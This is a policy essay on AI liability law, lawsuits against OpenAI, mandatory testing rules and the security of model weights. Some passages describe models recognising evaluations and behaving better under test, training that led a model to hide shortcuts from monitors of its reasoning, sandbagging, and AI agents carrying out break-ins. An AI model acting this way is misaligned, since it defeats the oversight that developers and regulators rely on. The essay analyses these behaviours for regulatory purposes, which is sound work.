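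The threat of a lawsuit also depends on what victims can find out. From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration kept 5.8 million reports of device problems in a database that the public could not see. An increase in public reports made lawsuits more likely, but hidden reports had no effect. A duty to report AI incidents would therefore do more to strengthen liability if the reports were public.

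### The law on AI

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is due to apply from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and explicitly covers software, including AI systems. Manufacturers are strictly liable for harm from a defective product, meaning one that is less safe than people are entitled to expect. This includes medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for chatbots. A company also stays responsible for software it still controls after the sale, for example through updates.

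The directive makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm, provided the victim shows that this is likely. In the example above, the company loses $350,000 by choosing the safer design. If a rule let every victim prove the cause, the company would gain $400,000 from that choice instead.

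But a manufacturer can normally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence weakens the incentive to investigate dangers that nobody yet understands, of which AI has many. Business groups' main objection to the revision was that it would harm innovation. Evidence from medical devices gives some support to the claim that liability delays products, but little to the claim that it reduces research.

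A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault, including harm outside product liability, such as discrimination by a hiring system. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

In the United States, liability for AI depends mainly on state law, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. Since 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in their defense that the AI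 acted autonomously.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after he discussed suicide with ChatGPT and then killed himself. Dozens of private lawsuits have followed, some with a more direct link between the chatbot and the harm than others. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, for example, describes a suit in which parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to cut back the medicine that was keeping her alive.

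Three other suits concern a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss them, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. OpenAI also argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. If courts accept that ChatGPT is not a product, strict liability would not apply to chatbots, and victims would have to rely on negligence or other claims.

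In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its claims include negligence and product liability (Hooker 2026, *State sues big tech giant claiming it hawked harmful product*). In September, the state asked a judge to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing new models without outside guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

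On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the suits and report that the states have the same lawyers. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for young users that many other AI products lack.

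These eight suits rest on consumer protection law, which creates a different incentive from product liability. Part of the complaint is that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety. A company can reduce the risk of such a claim by making the product safer, but also by promising less, which costs almost nothing.

Still, such suits can change products. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram in a settlement with nearly every state. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Meta then quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI also wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Carmakers in the 1960s likewise worried about paying for cleaner exhausts alone. A company that is sued still has this worry unless its rivals expect to be sued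 too.

### Did the lawsuits make ChatGPT safer?

| Date | Lawsuits | Safety features in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Raine family sues on 26 August | Reminders to take a break, on 4 August |
| September 2025 | | Parental controls, on 29 September |
| October 2025 | | Model update to handle users in distress |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits in California | |
| January 2026 | | Age prediction, which applies extra protections to users who seem to be under 18 |
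| June 2026 | Florida sues | |
| August 2026 | | ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls |
| October 2026 | Eight states sue | |

The state lawsuits of 2026 came after most of the features, so they could have influenced those features only if OpenAI anticipated the suits. The same is true of the Raine lawsuit and the break reminders, which came before it.

The parental controls are the best candidate for a direct effect. OpenAI announced plans for them on the day the Raine family sued, and released them five weeks later. But the company was also under other pressure. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children, and California's legislature passed a bill on companion chatbots. OpenAI announced its plans for age prediction on the same day that bereaved parents, including Adam Raine's father, testified in the Senate. It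 is unclear from the dates how much OpenAI was responding to the threat of damages rather than to bad publicity or the prospect of new laws.

A proper test would compare OpenAI with similar companies that had no reason to fear a lawsuit, just as Galasso and Luo compared different categories of medical devices. No other chatbot company can serve as that comparison, because they all watched the same cases.

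Most of the features were also not new. Parental controls have existed for decades, and YouTube began estimating the ages of American users in August 2025. The work on responding to users in distress comes closer to safety innovation. OpenAI reported that its updated model responded as intended in 91 percent of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, and the result does not show how many people the update helped.

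OpenAI kept changing its product while the lawsuits were open, although plaintiffs could try to use each change as evidence that the older version was defective. Making such changes during a lawsuit is probably easier with software, because a company can update a chatbot in weeks without a regulator's approval. Leaving a known problem in place would also expose the company to new claims every day.

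### Damages for disasters that have not happened

None of this solves the problem of harm too large for a company to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes solving it with strict liability for harm from dangerous AI systems, together with punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, the developer would also pay for the uninsurable risk it had taken.

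In simplified form, the punitive damages for each accident would be

*U* / *p*,

where *p* is the yearly chance of the smaller accident and *U* is the expected yearly harm from disasters too large to insure. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that does $50 million of harm, and a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion. *U* is then $100 million, and the punitive damages are $10 billion. A precaution that halves both risks would save the developer only $250,000 a year under ordinary liability, but about $50 million a year under Weil's rule.

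Under this rule, a developer could avoid the damages by preventing the smaller accident in a way that leaves the disaster just as likely, which resembles gaming a test. Weil therefore wants higher punitive damages where the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of disaster. A court would have to judge how closely the accident and that risk are connected.

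It would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If one expert put that chance at one in 100,000 and another at one in 10 million, the punitive damages would be $10 billion by the first estimate and $100 million by the second. Viscusi objects even to ordinary punitive damages because companies cannot predict them and so cannot tell which precautions are worth the money. American law is another obstacle, because most states reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court also held in 2003 that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in the example they are 200 times the compensation.

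Viscusi and Moore's finding that very high liability costs reduce research is a less persuasive objection. They measured all kinds of research, and a developer that abandons a model because it cannot afford the risk is responding as Weil intends. The objection is stronger if the risk estimate is too high, because the rule could then stop a useful and fairly safe product.

### Insurance

Punitive damages deter only a company that can pay them, so Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. Developers would then pay a yearly premium to cover a remote risk, and an insurer that charges less for safer models gives them a reason to improve their models before anyone is hurt. Insurers can also inspect what they cover, as American boiler insurers have done since the nineteenth century. Because they see the claims against many companies, they may notice a danger before any one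 company does.

Liability insurance can encourage developers to make AI safer only if insurers can tell which models are safer. Boiler insurers could learn from past explosions, but AI insurers have few claims to study, and the technology changes every few months. An insurer that cannot measure the danger may charge everyone the same or ask for certificates and written policies. In the second case, developers would spend money on the paperwork that lowers their premiums, much as the GDPR led companies to buy tools for managing consent.

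Insurers may also refuse to sell cover. In the 1980s they sharply raised American liability premiums and sometimes denied cover, although Viscusi notes that products had not become more dangerous. In late 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies. If insurance were compulsory and nobody sold it, the requirement would amount to a ban. Supporters might welcome that for the most dangerous models, but small developers would probably lose cover first.

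The insurance scheme for American nuclear power offers a partial solution. Each reactor operator buys about $500 million of cover, and if an accident costs more than that, all operators must contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Because every operator pays for a serious accident at any plant, each has a reason to care about its rivals' safety. Frontier developers could form a similar pool. But the law caps the nuclear industry's liability at about that total, so operators have no financial reason to prevent damage above the cap. A similar cap for AI would exclude the harm that Weil's punitive damages are meant to cover.

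## Mandatory testing and disclosure for AI developers

Courts and insurers need to know how dangerous a model is before they can make its developer pay for the risk, and most of that information comes from the developer. Three laws require developers to look for dangers and disclose some of what they find. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply to frontier developers, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The laws mostly require procedures that the leading developers had already adopted voluntarily, so they put less pressure on companies to invent than the Clean Air Act did. But the European rules also set standards for the quality of the tests, which could lead to better tests.

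### The three laws

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The most advanced general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10^25 calculations | Models trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Same as SB 53 |
| Who has the main duties | Every provider of such a model | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
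| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The AI Act describes developers' duties in general terms. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets them out in detail. The European Commission calls the Code voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must demonstrate compliance with the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

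One part of the EU's Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems (those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring) to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

Both American laws became milder before they were final. Earlier Californian proposals included compulsory outside audits and a "kill switch" for some models, according to the law firm Steptoe. Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. The amendments also let developers keep risk assessments of models used internally private, as long as they send the state a summary.

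In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought the law close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. The bill that the legislature originally passed would also have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not.

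The New York law is still stricter than California's on incident response, ownership disclosures, penalties and oversight, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The duties may grow, because a new state office can write further reporting rules, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

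The federal government may override both laws. In late 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that have them (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stands unless Congress or a court overrides it.

In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, published a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers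 of advanced AI. Developers cannot be sure whether state or federal government will check their work in a few years. But the draft contains duties similar to the states', so better tests would probably remain useful under either set of rules.

### What developers must do

| Duty | Words of the rule | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework (SB 53) | "write, implement, comply with" | Process |
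| Report critical incidents (RAISE Act) | "seventy-two hours" | Process |
| Test the model before release (Code) | "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" | Process, with a demand on quality |
| Give testers enough time (Code) | "at least 20 business days" for most tests | Process |
| Make safeguards hard to defeat (Code) | "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | Performance, without a number |
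| Release the model only if its risks are acceptable (Code) | "determined to be acceptable" | Performance, with a limit the developer chooses |
| Encrypt the model's stored parameters (Code) | "at least 256-bit security" | Technology, with alternatives allowed |

The American laws consist almost entirely of process requirements. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to publish a framework that describes its approach to using outside testers, and to report how far they were involved with each new model. It does not require the developer to hire any.

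None of the duties clearly demands more than existing technology can deliver. The Code comes closest, because it calls for state-of-the-art methods throughout. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, "beyond best practice". Developers must therefore keep up with the forefront. The Code's introduction says that the chapter should encourage them to advance it, but none of the commitments requires them to. SB 53 requires less, since developers need only describe how they incorporate standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

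A standard that moves with the state of the art spreads good methods quickly, because when one developer publishes a better test, its rivals have to adopt it or show that a less advanced method is enough. But the inventor gains no advantage over those rivals and may have committed itself to a more expensive test, so it has a reason not to disclose the method, as Jaffe and Palmer warned of pollution standards.

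Samwald and colleagues left room in the Code for more efficient methods. If a developer can show that an alternative is at least as safe and more efficient, the Code treats it as an advance that others should consider adopting. This follows Porter's advice to set the goal and leave the method open. This approach works only if someone can measure whether the alternative is at least as safe.

### Limits that developers choose

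Under the Code, a developer may release a model only after determining that its risks are acceptable, but the developer decides what is acceptable. It must define measurable tiers for each major risk, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. SB 53, as published in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), likewise refers to the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer".

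CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that developers define these tiers in advance, so that they can't raise their tolerance for risk just before a release. A developer can still revise its limits between models. In California, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Under the Code, it must list the changes with reasons, and give the EU's AI Office, which enforces these duties, access to the new version within five business days.

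California can fine an AI developer for breaking its own safety framework, which gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less or to make its promises vaguer. Suppose one developer's framework allows no more than 1 percent of attempts to get bomb-making instructions from its model to succeed, and another's allows 5 percent. Tests find a rate of 2 percent for the first model and 4 percent for the second. If both developers release their models, the first has broken its framework and can be fined. The second has complied, even though attempts to get the instructions from its model succeed twice as often.

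In an early accusation under SB 53, a watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and so perhaps the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026).

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over break-ins by the company's AI agents. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes a further claim of public nuisance, a kind of claim much older than any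 AI law.

SB 53's reporting duty would not cover many break-ins of this sort. An incident generally counts only if it kills or injures someone, or if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A hack that costs a company $5 million and hurts nobody does not qualify, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. An AI regulator could learn from these ordinary hacks, just as carmakers and their regulators learned a lot from ordinary crashes.

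The reports California does receive are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised yearly summaries. Like the hidden reports on medical devices, these reports are unlikely to strengthen liability much.

### What was new

According to SB 53, the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. Developers also regularly released system cards, which describe a new model and how they tested it. SB 53 accepts a system card as the required transparency report if it contains the right information, so a developer can comply largely by using documents it was already producing.

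Developers may have done some of this voluntary work because they expected laws on AI safety. European lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act in 2023, and inventors of scrubbers had likewise prepared for a law they expected. A company might also publish a framework hoping to make a law unnecessary. It is unclear from the dates whether developers acted for these reasons or out of sincere concern about safety.

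The clearest change is that a developer can now be fined for breaking a promise. It must also keep publishing even if its rivals stop. These changes should matter most for companies that had been doing less than the leaders. According to SB 53's preamble, some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. In this respect the laws resemble American car-safety rules of the 1990s, which mostly spread technology that already existed.

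In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with it. METR (2025), a research group that tests frontier models, released a template that other companies can adapt, based mainly on the Code and to a lesser extent on a comparison of earlier voluntary policies. A template is not a safety innovation, though it makes compliance cheaper and may help a small developer notice a risk it had overlooked.

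It is harder to tell whether developers now spend more on testing. None of the three laws makes them publish their spending or the number of people who work on safety. Under the Code, they have to tell the AI Office what access and other resources their internal and outside testers received, so the office could eventually measure a trend. Even a clear increase would be difficult to attribute to the law, because more capable models need more testing anyway. There are too few frontier developers to get a reliable result by comparing those just above and just below the $500 million threshold, the way researchers have compared companies inside and outside the European carbon market.

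### What the rules cost

The best-known cost estimates for the AI Act concern high-risk systems, not frontier models. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that compliance would add about €29,000, or 17 percent, to the cost of a €170,000 system. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, used their work to predict a cost of €31 billion over five years. Some of Renda's team replied that this was far too high, because the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, a small share of the total, and only to companies that had been doing none of the required work.

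The law's cost to frontier developers also depends mainly on how much testing they would do without it. Suppose a company tests a model for the four risks that every signatory of the Code must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Testing for each risk takes ten people 20 working days, at $2,000 per person per day. The total is $1.6 million per model, or about 0.3 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. If the company would have done three-quarters of this testing voluntarily, the law adds only $400,000 to its costs.

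These invented figures leave out computing power and, more importantly, delay. If a new model would earn an extra $10 million a week, a four-week delay would cost $40 million, 25 times as much as the testers. Developers can avoid some of this cost by testing during training. They may therefore value a faster safety test more than a cheaper one, and would pay an evaluation company that could shorten the wait.

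The example also shows how weak the American fines are. A company that promised these tests in its framework and then skipped them would save more than California's maximum fine for one violation, though it would have to lie about the tests or admit to skipping them, which could lead to further fines and bad publicity. The European maximum, which is never below €15 million, is a stronger deterrent.

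### Why a good test result may not mean a safe model

All this spending is useful only if the tests measure safety. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that AI tests cannot do this the way crash tests do. A crash test rests on a causal theory. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 kilometres per hour should also protect them at 30. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting a model's answers to one set of questions from its answers to another.

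One paper illustrates the limits of benchmarks with an imaginary test for a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. Every dangerous request in the test happens to contain the word "help", and no safe one does. A model could get full marks by refusing only requests that contain that word, but it would then answer a child who asked for "instructions for building a bomb". The paper concludes that no benchmark, however large, can show how a model will behave in future, and proposes that a person should approve every decision in high-risk uses.

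The contrast with cars is overstated. The physics was correct for airbags too, but a high-speed test with a dummy the size of an average man did not rule out the deaths of children and small adults in slower crashes.

The conclusion about benchmarks also goes too far, because sampling can work without a causal theory. If testers pick *n* conversations at random from real use and find no dangerous answers, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below roughly

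3 / *n*.

If a random sample of 3,000 conversations contains no errors, the error rate is probably below one in a thousand. This holds even if nobody understands the model, as long as future conversations resemble the sample. But demonstrating a rate below one in a million takes 3 million conversations, and attackers don't choose requests at random. An attacker who finds the one wording that works can use it repeatedly. Random sampling is therefore much better suited to everyday errors than to deliberate misuse, which laws on frontier models mostly address.

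Another difficulty is that a model may recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. A language model can recognise a test without anyone intending it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests.

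If a model misbehaves in a share *f* of real cases, and recognises a share *r* of tests and behaves well in those, the measured rate is

(1 − *r*) × *f*.

Suppose *f*, the share of unrecognised tests in which a model misbehaves, is 5 percent, and the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, it appears to misbehave in only 1 percent of cases, which would satisfy the one-in-a-hundred standard. If the developer then makes its tests more realistic, so that the model recognises only 40 percent of them, the measured rate rises to 3 percent. The model now fails even though it is no more dangerous, so a fixed limit can penalise a developer for improving its tests.

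Training can also improve a measurement without improving the behaviour behind it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which the company penalised the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to this written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

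The model had become harder to monitor, but a regulator who saw only the first figure would think it had become much more trustworthy. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. A rule that limited the number of openly discussed shortcuts would reward developers for deliberately doing what Google did by mistake. The Code addresses this danger by requiring developers to report the limits of their safeguards to the AI Office, including whether training against bad behaviour makes it harder to detect later.

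### Can a testing duty improve the tests?

Tests are bad partly because demand for good ones is weak. Before 2025 a developer that used an easy test risked little, and a company with a better test had few customers who needed it. The Code changes this by requiring tests to be reproducible and to have external validity, meaning that the results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. Testers must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities, and try at least as hard as a real attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities.

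Nobody can yet meet these requirements perfectly, so they create a market for research on measurement. Engelhard and other catalyst makers had a similar opportunity after 1970. Independent evaluators such as METR could play the same role in AI, since the Code generally requires outside tests in addition to the developer's own. The Code also requires that evaluators get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which makes it easier to find out what the model can really do.

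But the Code lets developers skip the outside tests in some cases. One is when they cannot find a qualified evaluator, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. They then only have to take the extra uncertainty into account. Another is when the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has already gone through the process. To use this exemption, a developer has to show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on simple tests of ability. This requirement gives developers a reason not to test thoroughly what the model can do.

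A bigger problem is that developers, as the buyers of safety tests, have an incentive to choose lenient ones. A carmaker that bought a better catalyst was more likely to pass the emissions test, but a developer that buys a more searching safety test is more likely to fail it. European carmakers paid the laboratories that tested their cars, and the results came to differ widely from real-world performance. The Code tries to prevent this by requiring that outside evaluators have no financial dependence on the developer. That requirement is hard to meet in an industry with so few customers, especially if evaluators depend on their fees for income.

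The AI Office can reduce what developers gain from lenient tests by checking the tests itself. Developers have to include at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the office can ask for many more. With enough samples, a reader could notice that a test was too easy or that the model had recognised that it was being tested. The AI Office will need people who can do this, just as the Environmental Protection Agency had engineers who could scrutinise carmakers' catalyst data in 1973.

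## Security requirements for AI developers

Testing and safeguards protect the public only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who steals a copy can remove the safeguards and run it unmonitored. European and Californian rules therefore cover security too, but developers can meet most of the requirements with existing products. Defending a model against a hostile government takes technology that was not ready in 2024, and no law clearly requires developers to create it.

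### What a thief would steal

The main target is a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid these costs and could run a model for less than half a cent per 750 words or so. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that many safeguards are part of the weights, so a thief could remove those safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version.

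The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Models from Meta and Mistral did leak, but both companies had given copies to outsiders. The lack of known thefts is only weakly reassuring, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place. RAND notes that the most advanced hacking groups usually operate for years before anyone discovers them.

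A developer that protects its model weights can still lose other things of value. A rival can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a method called distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that, according to three American agencies, Chinese companies do this to American models. Research ideas are also hard to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can pass some of them on in a brief conversation.

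### RAND's five levels

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing a password to bribing an employee or breaking in with guns. The experts judged how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. RAND set a security level for each class and generally assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could use the method it blocks.

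| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Within reach in mid-2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, regular software updates | Yes, with ordinary products |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | Yes, with industry best practice |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes copying harder, two independent layers of defence | Largely, with existing methods and much more effort |
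| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers | Only in part |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except in production, eight layers | No |

RAND said that security level 5 was "currently not possible". But it had left out measures that needed novel research or might prove unworkable, so the remaining work was mostly engineering. Carmakers were in a similar position in 1970, when they knew that catalysts worked but not how to put a durable one in every car.

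The limit on outgoing data shows how a level 4 defence works. The time a thief needs to copy the weights over a network is

time = size of the weights / rate of outgoing data.

One terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes to copy at a gigabyte per second, but almost four months at 100 kilobytes per second. The slower rate still allows roughly 20,000 words of text a second. Some of RAND's experts considered limits on transfer speed extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would hinder legitimate work. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's outputs as well, to slow thieves who hide stolen data in them.

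The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. A legislator who wanted to require level 4 or 5 would therefore have no agreed list of measures to copy.

### Where developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

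An outside assessment could easily miss defences that a company keeps secret. But Anthropic itself wrote in August 2026 that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who use previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer met that standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's list of attackers it does try to stop, which includes criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but only those state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

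Recent incidents show that less powerful attackers also get in. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, outside their assigned work. They did not take the weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI as part of a bug-hunting programme. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes the break-in as the latest in a series of breaches. If AI lets small groups do what once took a large one, the defences that RAND assigned to level 3 in 2024 may no longer stop the attackers they were meant for.

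### What the law demands

The EU's Code of Practice requires each signatory to set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, a standard close to RAND's security level 3. Signatories must also consider other attackers they expect, given what their models can do, but the Code does not explicitly require protection against hostile governments.

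An appendix lists the measures, such as a register of every copy of the weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and independent security reviews. A developer can substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. Much of the list also appears in RAND's first three levels, so a developer can comply mostly by using standard controls. The main exception is confidential computing, which the Code includes only "as appropriate".

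California's SB 53 is weaker because it sets no minimum level of security. A large developer's safety framework must describe how it secures unreleased model weights, but the company could describe only controls already covered by an ordinary security certificate it holds.

The two sets of rules also differ on reporting. Signatories of the Code must report a serious security breach, including theft of the weights, within five days. Under SB 53, a theft counts as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might never have to tell California that a foreign government had copied its best model. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a rule that would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as an incident.

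Neither the Code nor SB 53 is technology-forcing, meaning that neither obliges companies to invent anything. But if the Financial Times is right, the two companies may have to do more than they do now to meet even the Code's goal, which would make the Code fairly strict.

### Hospitals, identity theft and payment cards

Companies in other industries have faced security rules for much longer. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, studied American healthcare organisations, some of which invested in security before they had suffered a breach and others only afterwards. They used a hazard model, which estimates how likely an organisation is to have a breach next, given that it has not had one so far. In simplified form,

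breach rate = *h*(*t*) × e^(*aI* + *bP* + *cIP*),

where *h*(*t*) is the underlying rate at time *t*, *I* is early investment and *P* is outside pressure from regulation. Early investment went with fewer breaches and was more cost-effective than investment after a breach. But outside pressure weakened the benefit, which in this notation means that *a* was negative and *c* positive.

Kwon and Johnson conclude that voluntary investment achieves more than forced investment. This fits the worry that companies under a mandate buy whatever satisfies the inspector. It could also mean that well-run hospitals invest without being told to and would have fewer breaches anyway. Either way, forced investment may still help a hospital that would otherwise have bought nothing.

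Laws that require companies to disclose data breaches have had a modest benefit. American states adopted these laws at different times, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could compare states with and without them from 2002 to 2009. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), they estimate that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

Many of these laws exempted encrypted data, which gave companies a reason to buy one particular technology. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, found no fall in publicised data losses at hospitals that used encryption, and losses from internal fraud and missing computers rose. Encryption does not stop an employee who has the key, and it may make people less careful with their laptops. RAND warns that an overly prescriptive framework for AI could similarly distract a company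 from its own weak points.

Payment cards show the difference between requiring a security checklist and changing who pays for fraud. Shops that accept cards must follow a security standard written by the card industry. Assessors certified the retailer Target as compliant in September 2013, and weeks later hackers began stealing the details of 40 million cards. In October 2015 the card networks made American shops without chip readers liable for certain kinds of counterfeit fraud. Visa reported that by March 2019 such fraud had fallen by 87 percent at shops that had switched to chips, though some criminals moved to online purchases, where a chip does not help. The liability rule spread chip technology quickly but did not create it, since chip cards had already been common in Europe for years.

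### Confidential computing

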